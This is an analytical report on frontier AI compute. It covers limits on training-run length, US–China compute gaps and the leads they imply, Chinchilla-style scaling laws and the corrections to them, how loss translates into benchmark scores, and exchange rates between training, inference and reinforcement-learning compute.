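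The nine-month limit on training runs will start to matter at about the same time. Epoch AI's figure is 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2), and a short calculation reproduces it. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year for the same money and methods improve threefold, a month of training achieves about four times as much when it starts a year later. For a developer that wants a model by a fixed date, a run of T years then achieves an amount proportional to T × 4.05^(−T). This is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

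The length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and the interval for when it reaches its limit is August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing took its place, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold compute ratio would convert to a lead of 22 months instead of 17. Developers may well add chips faster to compensate. The limit also depends on how fast research improves training methods. If methods improved only twofold a year, developers would gain less by waiting for better ones, and the best run length would be 12 months.

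Growth in chip sales has already slowed. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip arrived and ChatGPT had just created the demand for it, and that growth then settled at 2.5-fold a year. A tenfold ratio in new chips equalled 15 months of growth at the 2023 pace and equals 30 months at the later one. There are hints of a further slowdown within the later period, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

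The largest developers show no such slowdown yet. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, a little over fourfold growth a year for three years. Higher prices may account for some of the increase. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic couldn't meet customer demand, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term contract prices.

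Money doesn't seem to be the immediate constraint either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) took Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth. Other companies are more stretched. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five of the largest technology companies spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year before, and that four of the five now invest more than their operations bring in. Analysts expect the five to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. But at the third quarter's rate they already spend $920 billion a year, so growth anywhere near 118% would require far more than $1 trillion.

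Anthropic's contracts also suggest slower growth. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which roughly matches Epoch AI's schedule of waits. Hindustan Times puts its total commitments at about $895 billion, with some $70 billion due within 12 months. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold, it would total around $100 billion over those months, and the company would have to buy perhaps a third of that capacity at short notice. Growth of two- to threefold a year in total compute by 2027 or 2028 therefore seems more likely than another two years of fourfold growth. A fall to 1.5-fold spending growth is still a forecast, and the spending data so far show nothing like it.

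### If compute slows, does capability slow with it?

According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of METR's time horizon. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate of fivefold annual growth gives √5-fold, or about 2.2-fold, annual growth.

Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, with A for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute:

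Y = F(A × C).

Algorithmic efficiency improves at a speed that depends on E, the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with λ and β above zero.

Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find once the easy ones are gone. Efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate only when E^λ and A^β grow at the same percentage rate, which means log A grows λ/β times as fast as log E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the model gets halfway to this steady state within months, because compute is growing so quickly.

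They add an assumption that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute. Both A and C then grow in proportion to the total. METR's horizon has also grown at a constant rate alongside compute since 2019, which in this model is possible only if F is a power law. A doubling of effective compute then always multiplies the horizon by the same factor, 2^γ. Putting the pieces together gives

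growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

The bracket does not depend on how fast compute grows, so the two rates rise and fall together. OpenAI's horizon and research compute have risen at nearly the same rate, so the whole multiplier is close to 1.

The model can also convert a compute ratio into a horizon ratio and a lead in months. The paper uses a seven-month doubling time for the horizon, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing at the same rate as the horizon, γ is roughly 0.5, so a leader with ten times the compute and the same methods as its follower has about three times the horizon. That is a lead of 11 months when the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth halves, the leader still has three times the horizon, but the lead becomes 23 months.

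Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the horizon rises in a straight line with compute, on logarithmic scales, among models that share the same methods. They used several sizes of two families of openly released models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within families and tests. The line flattened towards the top, possibly because Meta trained its larger models on the same amount of text as its smaller ones, which wastes some of the compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The support is modest because most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, the direct measurements on Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones, and some curvature remained. Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive, and they note that other theoretical models could produce the same straight lines.

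The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes the final growth rate continues afterwards. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach the same horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens while growth is slow.

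Events since then have not fit strict proportionality well. Horizons now double about every four months, compared with seven months in the model, even though chip sales grew more slowly after 2023 than before. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year over much of that time, so the rule may hold better inside a company than across the industry. But the new training methods behind reasoning models explain the faster doubling at least as well, and a model in which progress depends only on compute cannot account for a sudden change of method.

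The main model's largest omission is a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without extra chips. The model deliberately rules this out by assuming that only compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins, if it does. In an appendix they add research labour as a second input. Suppose labour and compute count equally, and AI systems keep research labour growing at its old pace while compute growth halves. If methods were improving threefold a year and compute was growing fivefold before the slowdown, the horizon's growth would fall to about 60% of its old rate, compared with 50% in the main model. So even a fairly large contribution from AI systems doing research would soften the slowdown only a little, as long as that contribution didn't accelerate.

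### The growth of Chinese training compute

Chinese developers are the best-documented case of unequal growth. Epoch AI compared the training compute of the ten largest language and multimodal models from China at each date with that of the ten largest from elsewhere. From late 2021 to January 2025, when Epoch AI took its data, training compute grew 2.9-fold a year in the Chinese group and 4.8-fold a year in the other. At its own growth rate, the Chinese group would have needed about two years to reach the other group's January 2025 level.

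Two years of growth at 2.9-fold per year implies a compute ratio of about 8.4. Measured backward along the faster trend, the same ratio is a lag of only 16 months, so "two years behind" and "16 months behind" are both correct descriptions of the same gap on the same day.

If both trends continued, the ratio would reach 23 by January 2027, with lags of 24 months looking backward and 35 looking forward. That extrapolation is uncertain, though. Epoch AI reports another defensible fit to the same data, in which growth is 3.5-fold in China and 4.3-fold elsewhere. With that fit, the forward-looking lag in January 2025 is about 18 months, and the ratio two years later is about 10 instead of 23. For the largest model in each group, the rates were 3.1-fold and 4.2-fold. Epoch AI also had to infer the compute of 11 important models from their benchmark scores, and its coverage of Chinese models may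 be thinner.

Chip supply is a reason to expect the ratio to stay large. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the best Western chips' lead in calculating speed over the best Chinese ones had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. China's harder problem is making enough chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Fewer than half the chips made at SMIC, which produces most of Huawei's, are usable, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage until at least the end of the decade. More recently, Understanding AI reported, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that America's share of the world's AI compute was still growing.

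### Giving up compute on purpose

Some of the people who build frontier models now want to slow down, but only as far as they think the American lead over China allows. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* discusses a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the size of this lead limits how much democracies can pace themselves. Qian asked in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

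It is easier to calculate how much a cut in compute shortens a lead than how large a lead is sufficient. If a leader gives up half its compute, its compute ratio halves, and its lead shortens by the time it needs to double its compute. That time is 12 × ln(2) / ln(g) months, where g is the annual growth factor, whatever the initial ratio. It is about five months with fivefold growth, and about three with fifteenfold growth in effective compute, when both sides have the same methods.

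| Share of compute given up | Months lost at 15× growth | Months lost at 5× growth | Months lost at 2× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 75% | 6.1 | 10.3 | 24 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 17.2 | 40 |

The last column is less alarming than it looks because it assumes growth has been slow for years, which also makes the lead longer. Starting from a tenfold ratio, halving the leader's compute removes 30% of the lead, whatever the growth rate.

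The size of the loss depends partly on what happens to research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a leader that halves its experiments along with its training loses about three months at first. The loss then grows towards five months because fewer experiments lead to fewer improvements in method. A follower that copies the leader's methods would also progress more slowly, so the leader's loss relative to that follower would stay closer to three months.

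In an analysis of an American slowdown, ChinaTalk similarly argues that restricting American companies' compute would take away a chunk of their lead but probably not all of it. It starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American companies can use about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so on those figures each halving of the ratio would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

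ChinaTalk puts the actual Chinese lag at six to seven months rather than 13, because Chinese developers recover about half of the lead by learning from American models. If they still recovered 6.5 months after American compute was halved, the American lead would be only about three months. If they instead recovered half of the lead, as they do now, it would be nearly five months.

A single cut in compute also reduces a lead much less than a permanent limit on growth does. If American developers limited their compute growth to twofold a year while Chinese developers grew theirs fivefold, a 16-fold American advantage would disappear in three years. If Chinese compute instead grew 2.9-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for Chinese models, the advantage would last about seven and a half years.

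## Scaling experiments: from compute to loss to benchmark scores

Dividing a compute ratio by a growth rate gives a lead in months but doesn't measure how much better the leader's model is. The most direct way to measure this is a controlled scaling experiment, in which researchers train the same kind of model many times on the same kind of text and change only its size and the amount of training. Any difference between the models must then come from compute.

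These experiments predict one quantity, called loss, very accurately. The further step from loss to performance on useful tasks is much less certain.

### What loss measures

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its score for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its *loss* is the average of these scores over a large body of text, and lower is better. Loss is measured in *nats*. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 13.5%, for the token that came next.

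A leader whose loss is 0.05 nats lower than its follower's gives the correct token a typical probability about 1.05 times as high, for example 14.8% instead of 14.1%. This ratio compounds with each token, so over a 100-token passage the leader gives the actual text a probability about 150 times as high as the follower does.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They found that loss falls as a power of compute. With their constant converted to FLOP, the law is

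L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050,

where C is the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), a cut of about 11%. Extended far enough, the formula drives the loss towards zero, which would mean predicting every word of every text with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must flatten out before then, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

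Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the missing floor. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the *irreducible loss*, which even an ideal predictor would suffer because people do not write predictably. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against text.

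The two teams disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for all its models. This made runs on less text look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which contributed to the earlier team's conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

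DeepMind tested its scaling advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants by recovering 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitting the formula. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the third term by about 13% at typical data sizes. Its fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged errors that it should have summed, as the original team confirmed. The early stop explains the paper's implausibly narrow error ranges.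 Error ranges that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss, in nats) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The corrected fit agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used, and with the two other methods in the original paper. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have since found the result robust to sizeable perturbations.

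Developers no longer follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run.

By the corrected formula, the small Llama 3 model reaches a loss that a well-proportioned run could reach with less than a fifth of the compute. Gopher's proportions were off in the opposite direction, and a well-proportioned run could match its loss with half the compute. Both calculations apply the formula beyond the sizes covered by the experiments, but they show that a compute ratio between two models can mislead several-fold if one developer chose its model's proportions for a different purpose.

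### The loss gap at 10^25 FLOP

If a developer always splits its budget in the best way, both penalty terms shrink in proportion to C^(−k), where k = αβ/(α + β). With the corrected constants, k is 0.178 and the whole formula reduces to

L = 1.817 + 0.0945 × (C / 10^25)^(−0.178).

The second part is the *excess loss*, which is how much the model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor. At 10^25 FLOP, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the best run would train about 310 billion parameters on 5.3 trillion tokens and have an excess loss of 0.0945 nats.

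A follower with a third of that compute has an excess loss of 0.115, so the gap is about 0.02 nats. With a tenth of the compute, its excess loss is 0.143 and the gap is about 0.05 nats. With the original constants, the gaps are 0.03 and 0.06 nats. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the irreducible loss. This matters because the two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.12 nats, more than twice the gap at a tenth of the compute.

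The 2020 law predicts that ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.18 nats at the same scale. The two teams used different text and different tokens, so their losses are not directly comparable, but much of the difference arises because the 2020 law has no floor. It predicts that every tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove.

The corrected law is a power law in excess loss, so a tenfold ratio always cuts the excess by the same proportion, 34%. Because there is less left to cut at each step, the gap in nats shrinks as both sides grow:

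| Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Follower's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 0.488 | 0.324 | 0.164 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.109 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 0.215 | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 0.143 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 0.095 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

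If returns were logarithmic, the last column would be constant. The scaling law is close to logarithmic only over a short range of compute. For a leader at 10^25 FLOP and a compute ratio of R, the gap is 0.0945 × (R^0.178 − 1), and when R is small, R^0.178 − 1 is close to 0.178 × ln(R). This logarithmic approximation underestimates the gap by about 10% for a threefold ratio, 19% for a tenfold ratio and 35% for a hundredfold ratio. It is accurate enough for comparing two rivals at one date, but not for comparing a tenfold ratio in 2020 with a tenfold ratio today.

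If a nat of loss is worth the same at every loss level, the table implies that compute advantages are becoming worthless. If capability instead depends on the logarithm of the excess loss, a tenfold compute ratio gives the same capability margin at every scale, so returns to compute are logarithmic. The loss experiments can't show which view is right, because they don't measure anything a user would recognise as ability.

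### From loss to a benchmark score

On most benchmarks, scores can't fall below what guessing earns or rise above 100%, and the ceiling is somewhat lower if the answer key contains errors. Ho and colleagues cite Owen (2024) as an example of research showing that scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve as compute grows, starting flat, climbing steeply through the middle, and flattening near the top.

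Because of the curve's shape, the same loss gap can correspond to very different gaps in benchmark points. Suppose a benchmark has a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, and that an improvement of 0.05 nats multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.7. The 2.7 is invented, but any fixed multiplier gives the same pattern.

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 points |
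| 10% | 23% | 13 points |
| 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

The same tenfold compute advantage can produce a 24-point gap on one benchmark and a 3-point gap on another, so a leader and a follower can report very different margins for the same pair of models. A small gap on an old, nearly saturated benchmark is weak evidence that the follower has caught up. Small gaps are also commonly misread on new benchmarks, where both models score near zero and the leader's advantage has yet to show.

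Chinchilla and Gopher provide a rough check from real models. The corrected formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, in the range where scores rise steeply as loss falls.

The S-shape also limits forecasting. Ho and colleagues, citing Owen, note that a model's score is especially hard to predict before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Scores near the floor give little indication of when the climb will start or how steep it will be, and on some tasks models seem to jump suddenly from failure to success.

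Later studies disagree about how predictable benchmark scores are. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law when only compute varies, as Krajewski and colleagues found in 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that noisy scoring and differences between developers' recipes often break such patterns. One response is to predict loss from compute and then score from loss, as Chen and colleagues did in 2024. Other researchers found that scores look more predictable if models are trained on the benchmark's kind of task after pre-training, though this also mixes the effect of compute with that of release date.

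The results conflict less than they appear to, because compute predicts scores well when one team trains all the models the same way and poorly when a comparison covers many developers. A comparison between a leader and a follower always covers more than one developer, so it falls in the second case.

### The best score that a budget can buy

Zhang and colleagues account for this variety by estimating how high the best models built with a given amount of compute tend to score, rather than the average score.

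Zhang and colleagues collected about 5,000 existing models, mostly from a public leaderboard of openly released models, and tested about 2,000 more themselves, covering 2022 to 2026. Most of these models are modified versions of a smaller number of *base models*. A company pre-trains a base model, and then that company or someone else adjusts it to follow instructions or solve problems. On six benchmarks, they paired each modified model's score with the compute used to pre-train its base model.

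For each benchmark they then drew an S-shaped curve that should have 98% of the models below it at any given level of compute. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pulls the curve up towards the highest scores. They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because outliers would distort a maximum. One modified version of Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. The higher-scoring version has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests that somebody tuned it to the test.

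At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest level of a set of maths problems | 54% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

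The attainable score rises steadily with pre-training compute. The scores of unmodified base models follow compute much less closely, and a base model trained with more compute quite often scores below one trained with less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the raw model's score. A leader's compute advantage may therefore not appear in benchmark scores until the leader has done the later stages of training well.

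Some of this contrast comes from the method. The fitted curve is not allowed to slope downwards, and an upper edge drawn over many modified versions of each base model is bound to be smoother than a single score per base model. The finding is plausible, but the comparison favours the modified models more than a like-for-like test would.

A better test is whether the curves hold for later models. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted curves to each period and checked them against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. The improvement is modest because most models easily stay under a limit set for the top 2%,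 so even a flat line does well. On a stricter measure, which also counts how far each model lies from the curve, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth compared with the flat line.

Maths did not fit the pattern, as the curve for MATH level 5 kept rising over time. Over the period covered by the data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A developer limited to small models could therefore get close to the maximum score in maths by waiting for better methods, while larger models kept a clear advantage on a test of broad knowledge. The same compute ratio can mean a short lead in maths and a long one in knowledge.

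Zhang and colleagues also found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the benchmarks, and only the largest clearly rose with compute. This gives some support to analysts who summarise models with a single number like the ECI. It also suggests that differences outside the main factor, such as the strength in coding that Ho and colleagues found in several of Anthropic's models, come more from training choices than from extra compute.

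If the best attainable score is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute, then a tenfold compute ratio multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor at every scale, at least on a test without a guessing floor. The loss gap shrinks with scale, so each nat of loss reduction must raise the odds by more as models improve. Going from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.164 nats, and going from 10^24 to 10^25 lowers it by 0.048, for the same proportional increase in odds. A given compute ratio can therefore have a constant effect on benchmark odds even though the gaps in the loss table shrink.

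### A tenfold gain in human terms

Nats and benchmark points are poor measures of how useful a model is. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tried to express a tenfold gain in effective compute in human terms. He describes the post as more speculative than his usual work.

He estimates that, once AI systems match strong human professionals, a tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms could simultaneously allow three times as many copies to run in parallel, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and improve quality by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. The standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities are spread. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average ranks around 300,000th,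 and someone three standard deviations above ranks about 2,700th.

| Starting rank among two million | Rank after a gain of 1.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000th (the middle) | about 230,000th |
| about 45,000th | about 1,400th |
| about 2,700th | about 27th |

Greenblatt also gives a simpler version, in which a tenfold gain improves a model's rank twentyfold. A model level with the 2,700th-best professional would then move to about 135th instead of 27th. He prefers standard deviations overall because he thinks the rank version predicts overly slow progress beyond the best humans, though ranks may work better around the top of the human range. In the standard-deviation version, a threefold gain would be worth a little under 0.6 standard deviations.

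The evidence for a gain of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute is thin. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on five human exams, with an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 per tenfold increase. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on competitive programming and a maths competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, which Greenblatt takes to mean compute for reinforcement learning. If so, total compute grew by less than tenfold, and the gain per tenfold increase in total compute was more than one standard deviation.

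He also considers two much higher estimates. People with larger brains have slightly higher IQs on average, and extrapolating this relationship to a tenfold increase in compute gives 2 to 6 standard deviations. The learning curve of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, gives 2 to 4. Greenblatt puts little weight on the brain comparison but says it raises his estimate, and he puts huge error bars on the result. The exam evidence deserves the most weight because it compares actual language models with people on the same questions, although exams are the kind of written test that language models are best at.

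Even if the figure is right, the value of an extra standard deviation of skill depends on the job. It is worth a lot where the best people achieve far more than good ones, as Greenblatt thinks is true of AI research. In other jobs, more skill soon stops helping.

Greenblatt's tenfold gain comes from better algorithms. Under the Chinchilla rule, a leader with the same algorithms as the follower but ten times the chips would train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters. Each copy would need about 3.2 times as much compute to run, so the leader could run about three times as many copies as the follower could of its smaller model. This happens to match Greenblatt's figure for copies, but the leader would not get the extra speed automatically.

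### Frontier models with secret recipes

The formula behind the loss gap of 0.05 nats comes from experiments far smaller than the models analysts want to compare. When Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size at a fixed budget, they used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, over 3,000 times less than 10^25. Their data also curved slightly as models grew, so forecasts from very small models differed from those based on larger ones. The power law has been useful well beyond its original range, but nobody outside the leading companies can check it at the scale of today's largest runs.

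Scaling experiments hold the training recipe fixed, but competing developers never use the same one. An experiment estimates how much better a company's model would be if the company repeated its own run with ten times the compute. A leader and a follower also differ in data, design and later training, and a poor balance between model size and training data can waste half of a run's compute, as it did with Gopher. The loss formula covers only pre-training, so it leaves out compute used for reinforcement learning or for letting a model think longer before it answers.

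Zhang and colleagues avoid the first problem by including many recipes, but they rely mainly on open models whose compute they can estimate. In a much smaller sample of leading models, including closed ones, GPQA scores still rose clearly with compute. Scores on MATH level 5 and on a mock version of the AIME, a school maths competition, showed no such pattern. Differences in later training, or scores already close to the ceiling, could hide an effect of compute on those tests.

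Outsiders can infer little from one model, as GPT-4.5 shows. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* called it perhaps the only model then available with solidly ten times the effective compute of its predecessors, and its gains looked disappointing. Pre-training may have mostly stopped producing gains, a tenfold increase may still have been too small to impress, or OpenAI may not have given the model good enough reinforcement learning. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by training a smaller model with the same recipe and giving both the same later training. Outsiders have to compare finished models from different companies and correct for differences in their recipes as well as they can.

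## Experiments that trade one kind of compute for another

The scaling formulas in the previous section describe pre-training only. A developer can also use compute for reinforcement learning (RL) or for inference, by letting the finished model think for longer or make many attempts at a problem. All three uses can raise the same benchmark score, but a tenfold increase in compute raises it by a different amount for each.

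An *exchange rate* between two kinds of compute is the factor by which one must increase to match the performance gained from a given increase in the other. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute can match its rival by using 30 times as much inference compute, the rate is 30-fold inference for tenfold training. If performance rises with the logarithm of each kind of compute, the rate compounds, so making up a hundredfold difference in training would take 900 times the inference compute. More generally, if k-fold inference replaces tenfold training, an R-fold advantage in inference is equivalent to an R^(1/log₁₀ k)-fold advantage in training.

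### Training against search in a board game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured such a rate under almost ideal conditions. He used Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. His program followed the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play each other to calculate their Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

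Performance rose smoothly with training compute, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Jones then varied the number of positions the trained models searched, from one to 512. With ten times the training compute, a model could reach the same performance using about one-fifteenth of the search compute, until the search was down to a single position.

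This surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement in play to take much less search compute than training compute, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that could come up.

Two years later, Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment for Epoch AI in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). They found that the exchange rate between search and training changes with the level of play, even in a game with exact rules and an exact measure of skill. Among weak players, it took about 40 times the search to replace 10 times the training. Among strong players, 13 times the search replaced 40 times the training, because larger models could not reach perfect play without some search. At perfect play, search and training could not be traded for each other.

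### From board games to language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also surveyed other ways of exchanging the two kinds of compute, including chains of thought, in which a model reasons in steps before answering, and repeated sampling, in which it makes many attempts and somebody or something picks the best. They concluded that the exchange depends mostly on the task:

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
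|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | 10–100× | about 10× |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100–1,000× | about 100× |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

The last row is based on programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can test every attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in it because they extended their formula over twice the range of the data behind it, and because a similar test on easier maths problems levelled off.

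Such large multiples are practical because answering one question takes far less compute than training. GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, a trillionth of its training compute. A million attempts at a single problem, at 1,000 tokens each, would take only a thousandth of the training compute. Doing the same for every question from millions of customers would take far more compute than training did.

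The more recent *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the scores and token counts of released models. To reach 70% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the best models at one level of training compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while models trained with about ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The paper estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a 25-fold increase in inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is very close to Jones's figure.

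Token counts also don't measure compute directly. If both groups of models followed the Chinchilla rule, the models with ten times the training compute would use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The smaller models would then have made up for their training deficit with only about 4.5 times the inference compute. This calculation is rough because real models depart from the rule, but it shows that counting tokens can overstate how much inference compute is needed to make up for less training.

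### How much reinforcement learning buys

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared RL compute with inference compute using two charts that OpenAI had released with o1, its first reasoning model. The charts plot scores on the AIME maths competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the slope was around half as steep.

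Because the slope for RL compute is half the slope for inference compute on a logarithmic scale, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concluded that a tenfold increase in RL compute gives the same gain as a threefold increase in inference, and a 10,000-fold increase the same gain as a hundredfold increase in inference. A later OpenAI chart, which follows training through o1 and o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Using Ord's rounded end points, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times as much RL compute on the first chart and 7,000 times as much on the second, so 10,000 is a generous rounding. These figures are also read off charts, one of which has no numbers on its horizontal axis.

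Ord also used results from Jones and Epoch AI to equate a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute with a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, the usual increase between GPT generations. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he concluded that matching one generation's increase in pre-training would take a million-fold increase in RL compute.

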